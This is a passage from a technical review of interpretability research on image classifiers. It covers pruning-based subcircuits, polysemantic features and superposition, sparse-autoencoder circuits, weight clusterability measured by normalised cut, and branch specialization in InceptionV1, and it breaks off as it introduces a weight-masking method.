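An untrained control is especially important for circuits that an optimiser has found, as work on supermasks shows. A supermask is a choice of which weights to keep in a random network so that it performs a task without any training of the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), masks chosen by a simple rule based on a separate training run gave 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Learned masks reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*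 (2019) reports masks that match a trained dense network. *Slot Machines* (2021) cites theoretical work showing that pruning a large random network can be as effective as training its weights, if the pruning method is good enough.

If a learned mask finds a small circuit that recognises zebras, the search itself may have created the zebra detector. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) deliberately uses masks this way, to extract small subnetworks that each recognise a single class. Hamblin and colleagues' circuits come from a ranking, not a learned mask, so applying the same ranking to an untrained network would instead show how much sparsity to expect from any filter, trained or not.

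In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) ran the corresponding check for learned masks in small recurrent networks that recognize handwritten digits. The masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, so they reflected something the networks had learned in training.

No one appears to have published the same comparison for the circuits of single features in an image classifier. The nearest test is in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reports a search for interpretable features in three language models and in randomly initialised copies of them. The search found none of 175 target features in two of the random copies, and 11 in the third. That is good evidence that interpretable features come from training, but the test involved no circuits, and a feature with no clear meaning could still depend on very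 few connections. Running the control on an untrained AlexNet would take little computing power, since Hamblin and colleagues did all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

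## Features that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. The unit may be responding to a pattern the images share, which people overlook because the difference between a cat and a car is much more striking. Or the network may detect cats and cars separately and add both results into the unit's output.

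The usual way to check whether a neuron detects one common pattern is to look at more images. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on LessWrong, gives sleekness as a pattern that cats and cars might share. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the neurons that researchers tested responded only to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite the InceptionV1 unit, and these showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a mixture of them. Still, looking at images can only rule out common patterns that somebody thinks of.

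Pruning can test whether cats and cars excite a filter through the same pattern, without requiring a guess about what that pattern is. Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to extract subcircuits, which preserve a feature's response to selected images only. If the pattern is shared, a subcircuit extracted for cats will also respond to cars, because the same kernels produce both responses. If the computations are separate, pruning for cats can remove the response to cars.

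Suppose a filter's response is 3 both to terriers and to metal cylinders, and one prunes it using only the terriers:

| Where the response of 3 comes from | Kernels kept | Response to terriers | Response to cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from a texture that both share | Texture | 3 | 3 |
| 3 from a snout channel or 3 from a metal channel | Snout | 3 | 0 |
| 2 from the shared texture, plus 1 from the snout or metal channel | Texture and snout | 3 | 2 |

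The metal channel does not activate on images of terriers, so its kernel gets an ActGrad score of zero and is removed early. The last row shows that the answer can be a matter of degree.

### Terriers and metal cylinders

To find candidates, Hamblin and colleagues took the 300 image patches that activated each filter in the regularised AlexNet most strongly, with at most one patch per image. They then looked at how all the channels in the filter's layer responded to each patch. If these response vectors formed clusters, the layer as a whole responded differently to kinds of image that all strongly activated the filter. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, determines the number of clusters from the data, and it rarely found more than two.

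One filter Hamblin and colleagues studied was conv5:9, a fifth-layer filter that responds to terriers' faces and metal cylinders. They scored the kernels separately for each group of images and extracted subcircuits at 70 sizes, from 50% of the eligible kernels (about 92,000) down to 0.5% (about 920). Correlation is a poor measure here because all the images in a group excite the filter strongly, so the responses vary little. Instead, they used the average error as a share of the average original response.

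Each subcircuit preserved the response to its own group down to small sizes, while the response to the other group broke down much earlier. Some subcircuits therefore respond normally to terriers but not to cylinders, and others do the reverse. Hamblin and colleagues took the smallest subcircuit for each group that kept the error on that group below 0.15, and compared the kernels in the two. The kernels overlapped heavily in the first layer and much less in later ones. They conclude that both computations start from the same simple detectors and then diverge. ActGrad's bias towards the first layer may explain some of the overlap there, but not the differences in later layers.

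To test whether any two sets of images would give different subcircuits, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them randomly in half and extracted a subcircuit for each half. Each subcircuit preserved the feature's responses to both halves equally well, and the two overlapped heavily in every layer. The researchers also repeated the main test on conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text, and it too separated into different subcircuits.

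Both cases are clear, but the search was likely to find clear cases. It would have been less likely to find a filter with a hidden common pattern if the whole layer responded similarly to that pattern across the images. The network's regularisation may also have helped separate the computations.

### How often the computations are separate

Evidence from ordinarily trained networks goes back only one layer. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) studied the penultimate layer of three ResNets. For each neuron (here, one channel), they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed, using the ActGrad formula without the absolute value. They then grouped the images into two clusters by the similarity of these contributions and treated each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. This doesn't change the network, and one can assign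 a new image to the virtual neuron whose cluster best matches its contributions.

To test the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP. Clustering by contributions grouped similar-looking crops better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, which also reflect the rest of the image. In ResNet-50, splitting the crops by appearance gave a large improvement for only "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons. Most neurons in that layer therefore seem to have one main meaning, at least when measured with CLIP.

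PURE assumes that each meaning has its own circuit, and because the number of clusters is set at two, it splits even a neuron with a single meaning. Neuron 271 responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts these in separate clusters, but the contributions from the previous layer, which PURE clusters, don't separate them. Dreyer and colleagues think that the neuron detects triangular shapes, which would mean that its seemingly unrelated responses have a pattern in common.

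In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rewired a ResNet-50. Channel 1660 in its penultimate layer responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they averaged the contributions from the previous layer's channels. They then compared the two sets of averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same channels contribute in the same proportions. They count a channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, and for this channel it was 0.47.

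They then replaced the channel with three copies. The first lacks the connections that mainly serve cauliflowers, the second lacks those that mainly serve clocks, and the third has only the connections that serve neither in particular. Adding the outputs of the first two and subtracting that of the third gives exactly the original output, because the third copy's connections are in both of the others and would otherwise count twice.

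Hesse and colleagues did this for every channel in the layer that met their criterion, and tested the copies on images they had not used for the rewiring. On average, the copy meant for a class responded at 114% or 125% of the original channel's level. The response of the copy meant for the other class was slightly negative, at −9% or −21%, and that of the third copy was close to zero. Almost all of the response in these channels therefore comes from connections that favour one of the two classes. The number of channels that qualify depends on the 0.5 threshold, which is somewhat arbitrary.

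### A circle detector built from arcs

A feature can have separate subcircuits without being polysemantic. The fourth-layer AlexNet filter conv4:53 responds to concentric circles. To test whether it detects them by combining simpler curves, Hamblin and colleagues recorded its response to 90-degree arcs, varying each arc's radius and the angle of its midpoint. The filter responded positively to most of the arcs, with peaks at particular angles and sizes.

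A subcircuit was then extracted for the arc at one peak and tested on the arcs at all the others. It still responded to arcs of different sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A subcircuit for an arc at another angle showed the same pattern. The two subcircuits overlapped by less than 0.1, though small circuits can overlap very little by chance.

The difference between size and angle makes sense geometrically. A larger arc at the same angle has edges in the same orientations, only longer and farther from the centre. Since each kernel works at every position, kernels that detect the small arc can also detect the large one. An arc at a different angle has edges in other orientations, so it needs other kernels.

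The filter also had to avoid responding to squares. Hamblin and colleagues repeated the experiment with right-angled corners, which inhibited the filter at every size and angle. Again the subcircuits worked across sizes but not across all angles, and two of them overlapped by less than 0.1. Each subcircuit did preserve the inhibition when the corner was turned by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest this is because the turned corner has the same two line orientations, with one line shifted, so the same line detectors respond.

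Conv4:53 therefore combines several fairly separate computations, but they all serve one coherent concept. Pruning can show whether a filter uses one computation or several, but a person has to judge from the images whether the results belong together.

### Dense features made of sparse parts

The circle detector can also look dense because its circuit is a union of sparse ones. If two equally large circuits have an overlap of 0.1, each shares about 18% of its kernels with the other. Suppose the detector has four such subcircuits, one for each quarter of the circle, and all four share the same 18%. The whole detector then needs 0.18 + 4 × 0.82 ≈ 3.5 times as many kernels as one quarter. If each quarter needs 2% of the eligible kernels, the detector needs about 7%.

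A circle detector and conv5:9 might each need 7% of their kernels overall, but a diagram of how conv5:9 responds to a single photograph could be much smaller than a diagram of the whole filter. A complete circle contains arcs at every angle, so it uses all the parts of a circle detector at once. Conv5:9 responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, but a photograph usually shows only one of these, so only one part of the filter is strongly active.

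The subcircuits together probably don't make up the whole feature, either. Hamblin and colleagues chose the kernels for conv5:9 using only images that strongly excite it. A kernel that stops the filter from responding to ducks, but is inactive on terriers and cylinders, gets a score of zero for both groups. A circuit with only the terrier and cylinder kernels might therefore respond to many things that the original ignores. Hamblin and colleagues didn't test whether combining the subcircuits restores the filter's normal behaviour.

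### Superposition and the choice of nodes

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may be the wrong unit to use when counting connections. Olah and colleagues attribute these polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network presumably fits in extra features by spreading each one across many neurons.

For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

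d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only the second feature is present, with a strength of 1, the neurons' activations are d₂. A later unit can read out a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for the second feature and −½ for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The layer can therefore store three features in two neurons without error when only one is present. If the first two features are present together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror, an example given by Hesse and colleagues.

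Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. A later unit that depends only on the second feature needs one connection if the nodes are directions and two if they are neurons. In a real layer, a feature may be spread over hundreds of neurons, so the unit could need hundreds of connections to neurons but only one to a direction.

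Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because a network with no more features than neurons may still store those features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work from 2013 in which single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. In PURE, however, most neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer seem to have one main meaning, so how much the choice of nodes matters probably varies between networks and layers.

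Using features as nodes can also increase the number of connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons each have five meanings, their single connection stands for 25 connections between meanings. Some of those may be useful, and others may be only interference.

The fraction of possible connections that a circuit keeps can change even if the number it keeps doesn't. Two neighbouring layers with 768 neurons each have about 590,000 possible connections between them. Describing each layer with a dictionary of 6,144 learned directions, eight times as many, raises that number to about 38 million. A circuit with 1,000 connections would then look 64 times as sparse, although it would be no simpler to read.

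### Many circuits of ordinary neurons

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, keep neurons as the nodes and handle neurons with multiple meanings by extracting many circuits for each image. They start from neurons whose activation on the image is in the top 1% across the dataset. They set each neuron's activation to zero and see which neurons in the next layer respond less. They keep a connection if the drop is unusually large and if the images that most excite the two neurons overlap more than average. They repeat this from the newly added neurons, layer by layer, until they find no more connections. In ResNet-50, they extracted 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

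Silencing all the neurons in an image's circuits reduced ResNet-50's average output score from 17.2 to 6.4, while silencing equally many random neurons reduced it only to 15.7. In three vision transformers, silencing the circuits reduced average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while silencing random neurons reduced it only to 72.8%. The circuits therefore contain neurons that the networks need, but they might not work alone. Kwon and colleagues don't report what share of each network the circuits make up.

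When Kwon and colleagues loosened the threshold for connections in ResNet-50, silencing the resulting circuits generally did little more damage than silencing the original ones. They suggest that any one image engages only a small part of the network.

The method probably misses some important connections. It sets negative effects to zero, so it would omit the inhibition that keeps conv4:53 from responding to corners. It can also miss connections into polysemantic neurons. Suppose half of the images that most excite a neuron show cats and half show cars. A car detector in the previous layer can then share at most half of its top images with that neuron, so the connection may fail the overlap test. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and set the threshold at the average to limit it.

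### A graph of learned features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses learned directions as nodes instead. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and averages each autoencoder feature over the image's tokens. For a feature u in one layer and a feature d in the next, the importance of the connection is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

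Here m is the class score and u′ is the median value of u across the dataset. A connection is important if u is far from its median, d is sensitive to u, and the class score is sensitive to d. The search selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer most strongly connected to those, and so on back to the start.

The same search can use neurons, which allows a direct comparison. Faithfulness here is the share of the class score that a circuit recovers, averaged over circuit sizes from no nodes to all of them:

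| Model | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of autoencoder features | Random circuits of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

The learned features are much better at concentrating the decision in a few nodes. With only three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple goes from green colour to round shapes, then round fruit, and finally a feature specific to Granny Smiths. Interventions also suggest that such features affect the decision. The circuit for freight cars contained a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. Removing one such misleading feature for each of seven classes made the model better at telling the real object from its usual surroundings (the AUC, for which chance is 0.5, rose from 0.854 to 0.904). Overall accuracy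 fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

However, much of the complexity has moved out of the graph, some of it into the dictionary. Each autoencoder feature reads from all 768 entries of the residual stream. Some of the sparsity is also by design. Deeper layers generally needed larger dictionaries or more active features to explain 85% of the variance, although the last two layers needed fewer.

Each layer has an extra error node that holds the variance the dictionary doesn't explain. These nodes matter in some circuits, and in the Granny Smith circuit they seem to contribute substantially to the features in two layers.

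The rest of the complexity is in the residual replacement model's connections, each of which summarises the effect of a whole transformer block, whose attention heads and MLP together have about 7 million weights in a ViT-B. A connection shows that one feature influences another, but not how, whereas the diagram of conv3:56 shows every kernel in its circuit. A circuit of three features per layer is therefore not evidence that the network's own connections are sparse.

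*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reconstruction error by splitting the existing neurons. Like PURE, it clusters the contributions from the previous layer, but it then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, which always add up to the original neuron. If an input matters much more to one cluster than to the rest, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If it matters much more to several clusters than to the rest, their subunits share the weight. Otherwise, all the subunits get equal parts.

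On DINOv2, this raised a score for how similar each unit's top images are from 36.2 to 64.9, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best sparse autoencoder on that measure scored 56.9 and lowered accuracy to 82.9%. But the subunits are not sparsely active, and subunits of different neurons can represent the same thing.

Splitting a neuron into subunits does not necessarily reduce the number of connections. Suppose a neuron with 3,072 inputs is split into two subunits. Each has 1,000 inputs of its own, and they share the remaining 1,072. Each subunit then has 2,072 connections, about a third fewer than the original neuron, but together they have 4,144, about a third more.

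## Modules as clusters in the weights

Even if every feature in a network had a small circuit, the circuits could be so entangled that the network had no separable parts. One way to look for parts is to examine all the weights together instead of studying single features. A network has structural modularity to the degree that its weights divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured this in several families of image classifiers.

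### The normalised cut

They turn a convolutional network into a graph with one vertex for each channel in the hidden convolutional layers. Each edge is the kernel linking two channels, and its weight is the sum of the absolute values of the kernel's weights. In a fully connected network, the vertices are neurons and each edge is a single connection. Because of the absolute values, inhibition counts the same as excitation.

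For a division of the vertices into k groups X₁ to X_k, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i. The volume, vol(X_i), adds up the weights of all the edges at each of the group's vertices, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means the groups are weakly connected to each other relative to their volumes. Dividing by the volume penalizes splitting off one weakly connected channel, since a group with a single member always adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can add.

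Suppose a layer links inputs A and B to outputs C and D, and one puts A with C and B with D:

| Edges A–C, B–D, A–D, B–C | Weight leaving each group | Volume of each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1, 1 | 2 | 20 | 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of the weight that crosses between groups, here 10% and 50%.

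There are too many possible divisions to test them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method calculates a few coordinates for each vertex from the eigenvectors of a matrix of edge weights, then groups vertices that lie close together. Strongly connected vertices get similar coordinates, so they tend to end up in the same group. Filan and colleagues usually divided the network into 12 groups. In a graph with no structure, 11/12 of the weight would cross between 12 equal groups, giving an n-cut of 11. Their small convolutional networks scored between 10.90 and 10.95 before training.

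Any unevenness in the weights makes some divisions better than others, so a low n-cut is hard to interpret by itself. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the edge weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copies too. A network with a low n-cut has high absolute clusterability. It is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is also lower than those of its shuffled copies. In the example, shuffling the weights 9, 9, 1 and 1 puts both nines on the same unit in four of the six arrangements, and the best n-cut is then about 1.05. The score of 0.2 thus depends on the position of the large weights as well as their size.

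In ReLU networks, rescaling a unit's weights, as in the argument about weight decay, changes the n-cut but not what the network computes. Suppose a unit has an edge of weight 4 from its own group and an edge of weight 4 to another group. Multiplying the first by 4 and dividing the second by 4 reduces the share of the unit's weight that crosses between groups from half to 1/17. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to be clusterable. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem for ordinary networks, because it also scatters the large weights of a rescaled unit. The graph is also built from the weights alone, without any images, and Hamblin and colleagues found that weight size is a worse guide than gradients to which kernels a feature needs.

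### Trained networks against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. Dividing their n-cuts by 12 gives the approximate share of weight that crosses between clusters:

| Network | Trained | Average of its shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
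| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The differences are reliable but small. Inception-V3 looks by far the most modular of the six networks, but its shuffled copies are almost as modular. Shuffling changes neither the way the designers connected the layers nor the overall distribution of weight sizes, so these two factors account for nearly all of Inception-V3's apparent modularity. The learned pattern of connections between channels accounts for about 0.3 percentage points.

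Depth alone can also produce clusters. Suppose a network has four layers in a row, with the same total weight between each neighbouring pair. If the first two layers form one group and the last two form another, only one of the three sets of connections crosses between the groups, and the n-cut is 0.67. A random split into halves would give about 1. Some of the clusters in a deep network may therefore be little more than runs of neighbouring layers.

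Filan and colleagues also trained smaller networks themselves. The fully connected and small convolutional ones learned MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a version of VGG-16 learned CIFAR-10. They tested each network before and after pruning away 90% of its weights. The table gives the number of networks that were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles:

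| Network | Pruned | No regulariser | Dropout | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fully connected | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | No | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | No | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
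| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Of the five VGGs trained with both dropout and L2, one was more clusterable than all its shuffles before pruning, and four were afterwards. Overall, most of the CIFAR-10 networks were not relatively clusterable, and nearly all the exceptions needed both dropout and pruning. Unlike dropout, pruning is not common in ordinary training.

Pruning made the fully connected networks more clusterable relative to the shuffles. On MNIST without a regulariser, their average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.88, while that of the shuffles fell from 10.17 to 9.18. Pruning had the opposite effect in the small convolutional networks. Their n-cut fell from 10.69 to 10.46, but that of the shuffles fell to 10.03, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than one would expect from the sizes of their weights.

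The L1 results suggest that sparse weights do not necessarily form modules. L1 pushes weights towards zero, yet no network trained with it had a lower n-cut than its shuffles, where a lower n-cut means that the clusters are easier to separate. For the pruned fully connected networks on MNIST, the n-cut was 10.06, while the shuffles averaged 2.72. The remaining large weights may connect to the same few units, which would make the network hard to divide, whereas shuffling scatters those weights into small, isolated groups.

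An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had already found such failures. It divided pruned, fully connected networks into four groups and compared each network with 320 shuffles. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. On CIFAR-10, only one of ten was, and five were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks classified poorly, with 42% accuracy on shrunken grey versions of the photographs. The paper describes even the networks that beat their shuffles as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On MNIST, about half the weight crossed between the four groups.

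### Dropout, random labels and divided tasks

In the 2020 paper, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than all their shuffles, compared with one without dropout. In the 2021 experiments, dropout lowered the share of weight crossing between clusters in pruned MNIST networks from 74% to 70%, though it hardly changed that share in the shuffled networks. Dropout might have been expected to make clusters less distinct, because it makes any one input unreliable and so favors spreading weight across many.

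Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST and clustered the units in each hidden layer by how similarly they behaved, not by their weights. They too had expected dropout to reduce modularity but found a large increase. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, probably so that if dropout silences one, another can supply the same information. This explanation makes the effect less interesting, because a cluster of backup copies needn't be a part of the network with its own function.

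Redundant channels also cluster in larger image networks. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) compares two graphs of the channels in each layer of three such networks. One links channels that carry the same information, and the other links channels that are informative in combination. The graph of redundant channels was more modular at every depth, especially near the input, where 28% to 48% of channels had a single near-duplicate in their own layer.

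Filan and colleagues checked whether training produces clusters regardless of what the network learns. Fully connected networks that trained on random images with random labels, and failed to learn them, were no more clusterable than untrained ones. Pruning lowered their n-cut, but no more than it lowered the n-cut of the shuffles. When the set of random images was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than their shuffles after pruning. Clusters therefore seem to come with learning, even when the network learns nothing meaningful about images.

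Other experiments used tasks that seem to call for separate parts of the network. In the "halves" task, each picture shows two digits side by side. In one version, both digits belong to the same class, which the network has to name. In the other, the digits are unrelated and the network has to give the last digit of their sum, so it could use some units for the left half, others for the right, and combine the results at the end. If clusters reflect independent computations, the second version should produce more of them.

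After pruning, the share of weight crossing between clusters was lower than in the shuffles by 0.9 percentage points in the same-digit version and by 6.0 points in the sum version, which fits the prediction well. With pictures of clothing, the gap grew only from 2.9 points to 3.4, and the absolute n-cut was higher in the sum version.

Convolutional networks look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so Filan and colleagues stacked the two images in separate input channels instead. Of the ten unpruned networks that had to add the two images' classes, four were more clustered than all their shuffled versions, compared with none of the ten that saw two images of the same class. After pruning, none of the 20 were. So even a task designed to split into two parts didn't reliably produce clusters in a small convolutional network.

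There was less support for the idea that different clusters handle different kinds of image. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a mixture of handwritten digits and images whose vertical lines the network had to count. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Without dropout, the n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

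### Whether the clusters do distinct work

A clean division of the weights is useful for studying the network only if the groups do different things. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by comparing each cluster with random groups of the same size from the same layer. They split clusters that spanned several layers into one piece per layer to avoid mixing early features with late ones.

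First, they silenced each cluster and measured how much accuracy fell. In VGG-16, silencing a typical cluster found from the weights lowered accuracy roughly 1.5 times as much as silencing a random group. In ResNet-18, more clusters than expected were unusually important, but the typical cluster was no more important than a random group.

They then looked at which classes lost the most accuracy. If a cluster specialised in recognising dogs, silencing it should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on trucks. But in VGG-16, the gap between the most and least affected classes was about a third smaller for clusters than for random groups. Class-specific effects were rare in the other networks too.

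The clusters did better in a test based on synthetic images. Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite all the units of a cluster at once, which should be easier if the units respond to related patterns. In VGG-16, the clusters responded about 9% more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. For clusters based on correlated activity in a CIFAR-10 VGG, the response was about twice as strong, although units grouped by correlation are likely to respond together anyway. On the two-digit sum task, almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture. Overall, the clusters seem to group units that process related input patterns rather than units that serve the same class.

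Redundancy could explain some of this, since near-copies respond to the same images, but Hod and colleagues think it isn't the whole explanation. They trained CIFAR-10 VGGs without dropout or L2, which should leave fewer copies. In these networks, silencing a typical weight-based cluster reduced accuracy about 7% more than silencing a random group did. In the regularised networks, it had reduced accuracy only about half as much as silencing a random group. The evidence is indirect, because they didn't measure how many copies each network contained.

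Lange and colleagues raise the more basic question of what it means for two units to do the same job. A detector for pointed ears and one for floppy ears respond to different photographs, but both may raise the scores of dog breeds. Grouping units by their inputs would put these two in different modules, while grouping them by their effects would put them in the same one. Lange and colleagues measured similarity in four ways, each with and without rescaling. The two upstream measures compared units' responses to images or to small changes in the pixels, and the two downstream measures compared units' effects on the network's output or its loss.

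Measures in the same family mostly agreed about which units belonged together, but there was little agreement between families. Much of this split already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so larger classifiers may behave differently. Still, the result makes it risky to speak of a network's modules without saying what the units in a module share.

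A network can be strongly divided in structure but almost undivided in function. Béna and Goodman built small recurrent networks from two densely connected halves and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received its own digit, and to solve the task it only had to pass on whether that digit was odd or even. By two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. The clusters in the ImageNet classifiers that Filan and colleagues studied are much less isolated, with 24% to 66% of the weight crossing between them. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the number of groups differ.

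A graph whose vertices are channels would also miss modules that share units but occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for modules of this kind. In one type of recurrent network, they could selectively disrupt either of two tasks by deleting subspaces, but not by deleting groups of units. In vision models, they found separate subspaces for a picture's content and its artistic style, although the same units took part in both.

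### Branches in InceptionV1

A striking example of modules in an image classifier comes from an architecture that already has partitions. Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of four parallel branches, which process their input separately before the network joins their outputs. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined which features ended up in which branch. In the layer mixed3b, the branch with five-by-five kernels has 96 of the 480 channels, but it contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related features, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. The probability that 30 randomly placed features would all land there is less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, mixed3a, all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the 256 channels.

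Voss and colleagues suggest that related features gather in one branch because of a feedback loop during training. The later part of a branch can use only what the earlier part computes. If the earlier part happens to contain some features useful for detecting curves, the later part is more likely to develop curve detectors. Those detectors make such features more useful, so the earlier part tends to develop more of them.

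Kernel size is a simpler explanation, since curves need large kernels and the five-by-five branch has the largest, but it is probably not the only cause. Voss and colleagues argue that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features, yet their five-by-five branches specialise in different things. If kernel size were the only cause, some curves should appear in the large-kernel branch of mixed3a. Kernel size could still contribute, and retraining the network with equal kernels in every branch would test this directly.

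Does the architecture create the division, or only determine where an existing one appears? The original AlexNet offers some evidence. Its designers split the early layers between two graphics processors, and the first-layer filters sorted themselves into black-and-white edge detectors on one side and colour detectors on the other. The same split appears when researchers retrain the network, and also when they train it on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. (The version that Hamblin and colleagues pruned has no such partition.)

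Voss and colleagues then looked at the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute weights between the layers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white filters, meaning that the two kinds tended to connect to different filters in the next layer. The second pattern seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide by level of detail, and a small model with four branches in its first layer did divide this way.

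In the earliest layers, the branches seem to make an existing tendency cleaner and easier to see. The evidence for this is weaker in later layers. In AlexNet's later branches, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small groups of filters and found it hard to be sure they weren't reading patterns into noise.

Counting whole channels may also make the branches look more separate than they are. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features as directions, and at first trained them on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. But in an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely in the five-by-five branch, and the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which supports Voss and colleagues' observation, but many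 other features were spread across branches. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, a much later layer, most features were spread out.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued the search in the five layers after mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e. The five-by-five branch of mixed4a tended to hold features for complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had guessed. In mixed4b to mixed4e, the same branch tended to hold features for animals, with pose and position in the earlier layers and particular species in the later ones. In mixed4d, a one-by-one branch held much of the colour detection. These are selected examples, and the concentration is again partial. The animal-part features in mixed4d had between 40% and 60% of their strength in the five-by-five branch, which is a large share for a small branch but leaves about half of each feature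 elsewhere in the layer.

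## Modules as separate circuits for separate classes

The clusters that Filan and colleagues found depend only on how the weights connect. One can also start from a job that the network does, such as recognising aeroplanes, and look for the part that does it. A network has functional modularity to the degree that different jobs rely on different parts, which one can test by removing a part and checking which jobs the network does worse. If it gets worse only at recognising aeroplanes, the part is a module for aeroplanes, but if it gets worse at every class, they all need that part.

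Showing that a class needs its circuit therefore does not show that the circuit is separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When they consisted of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, so whether a network looks modular can depend on the size of the components that make up the circuits.

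### Leaving one class out

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among individual weights. They argue that units are too coarse because two tasks can use different weights but share a unit that does little more than pass signals along.

Their method learns a mask. They train a network as usual, freeze it, and give each weight a number l_i that sets the probability of keeping the weight:

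P(keep weight i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i))

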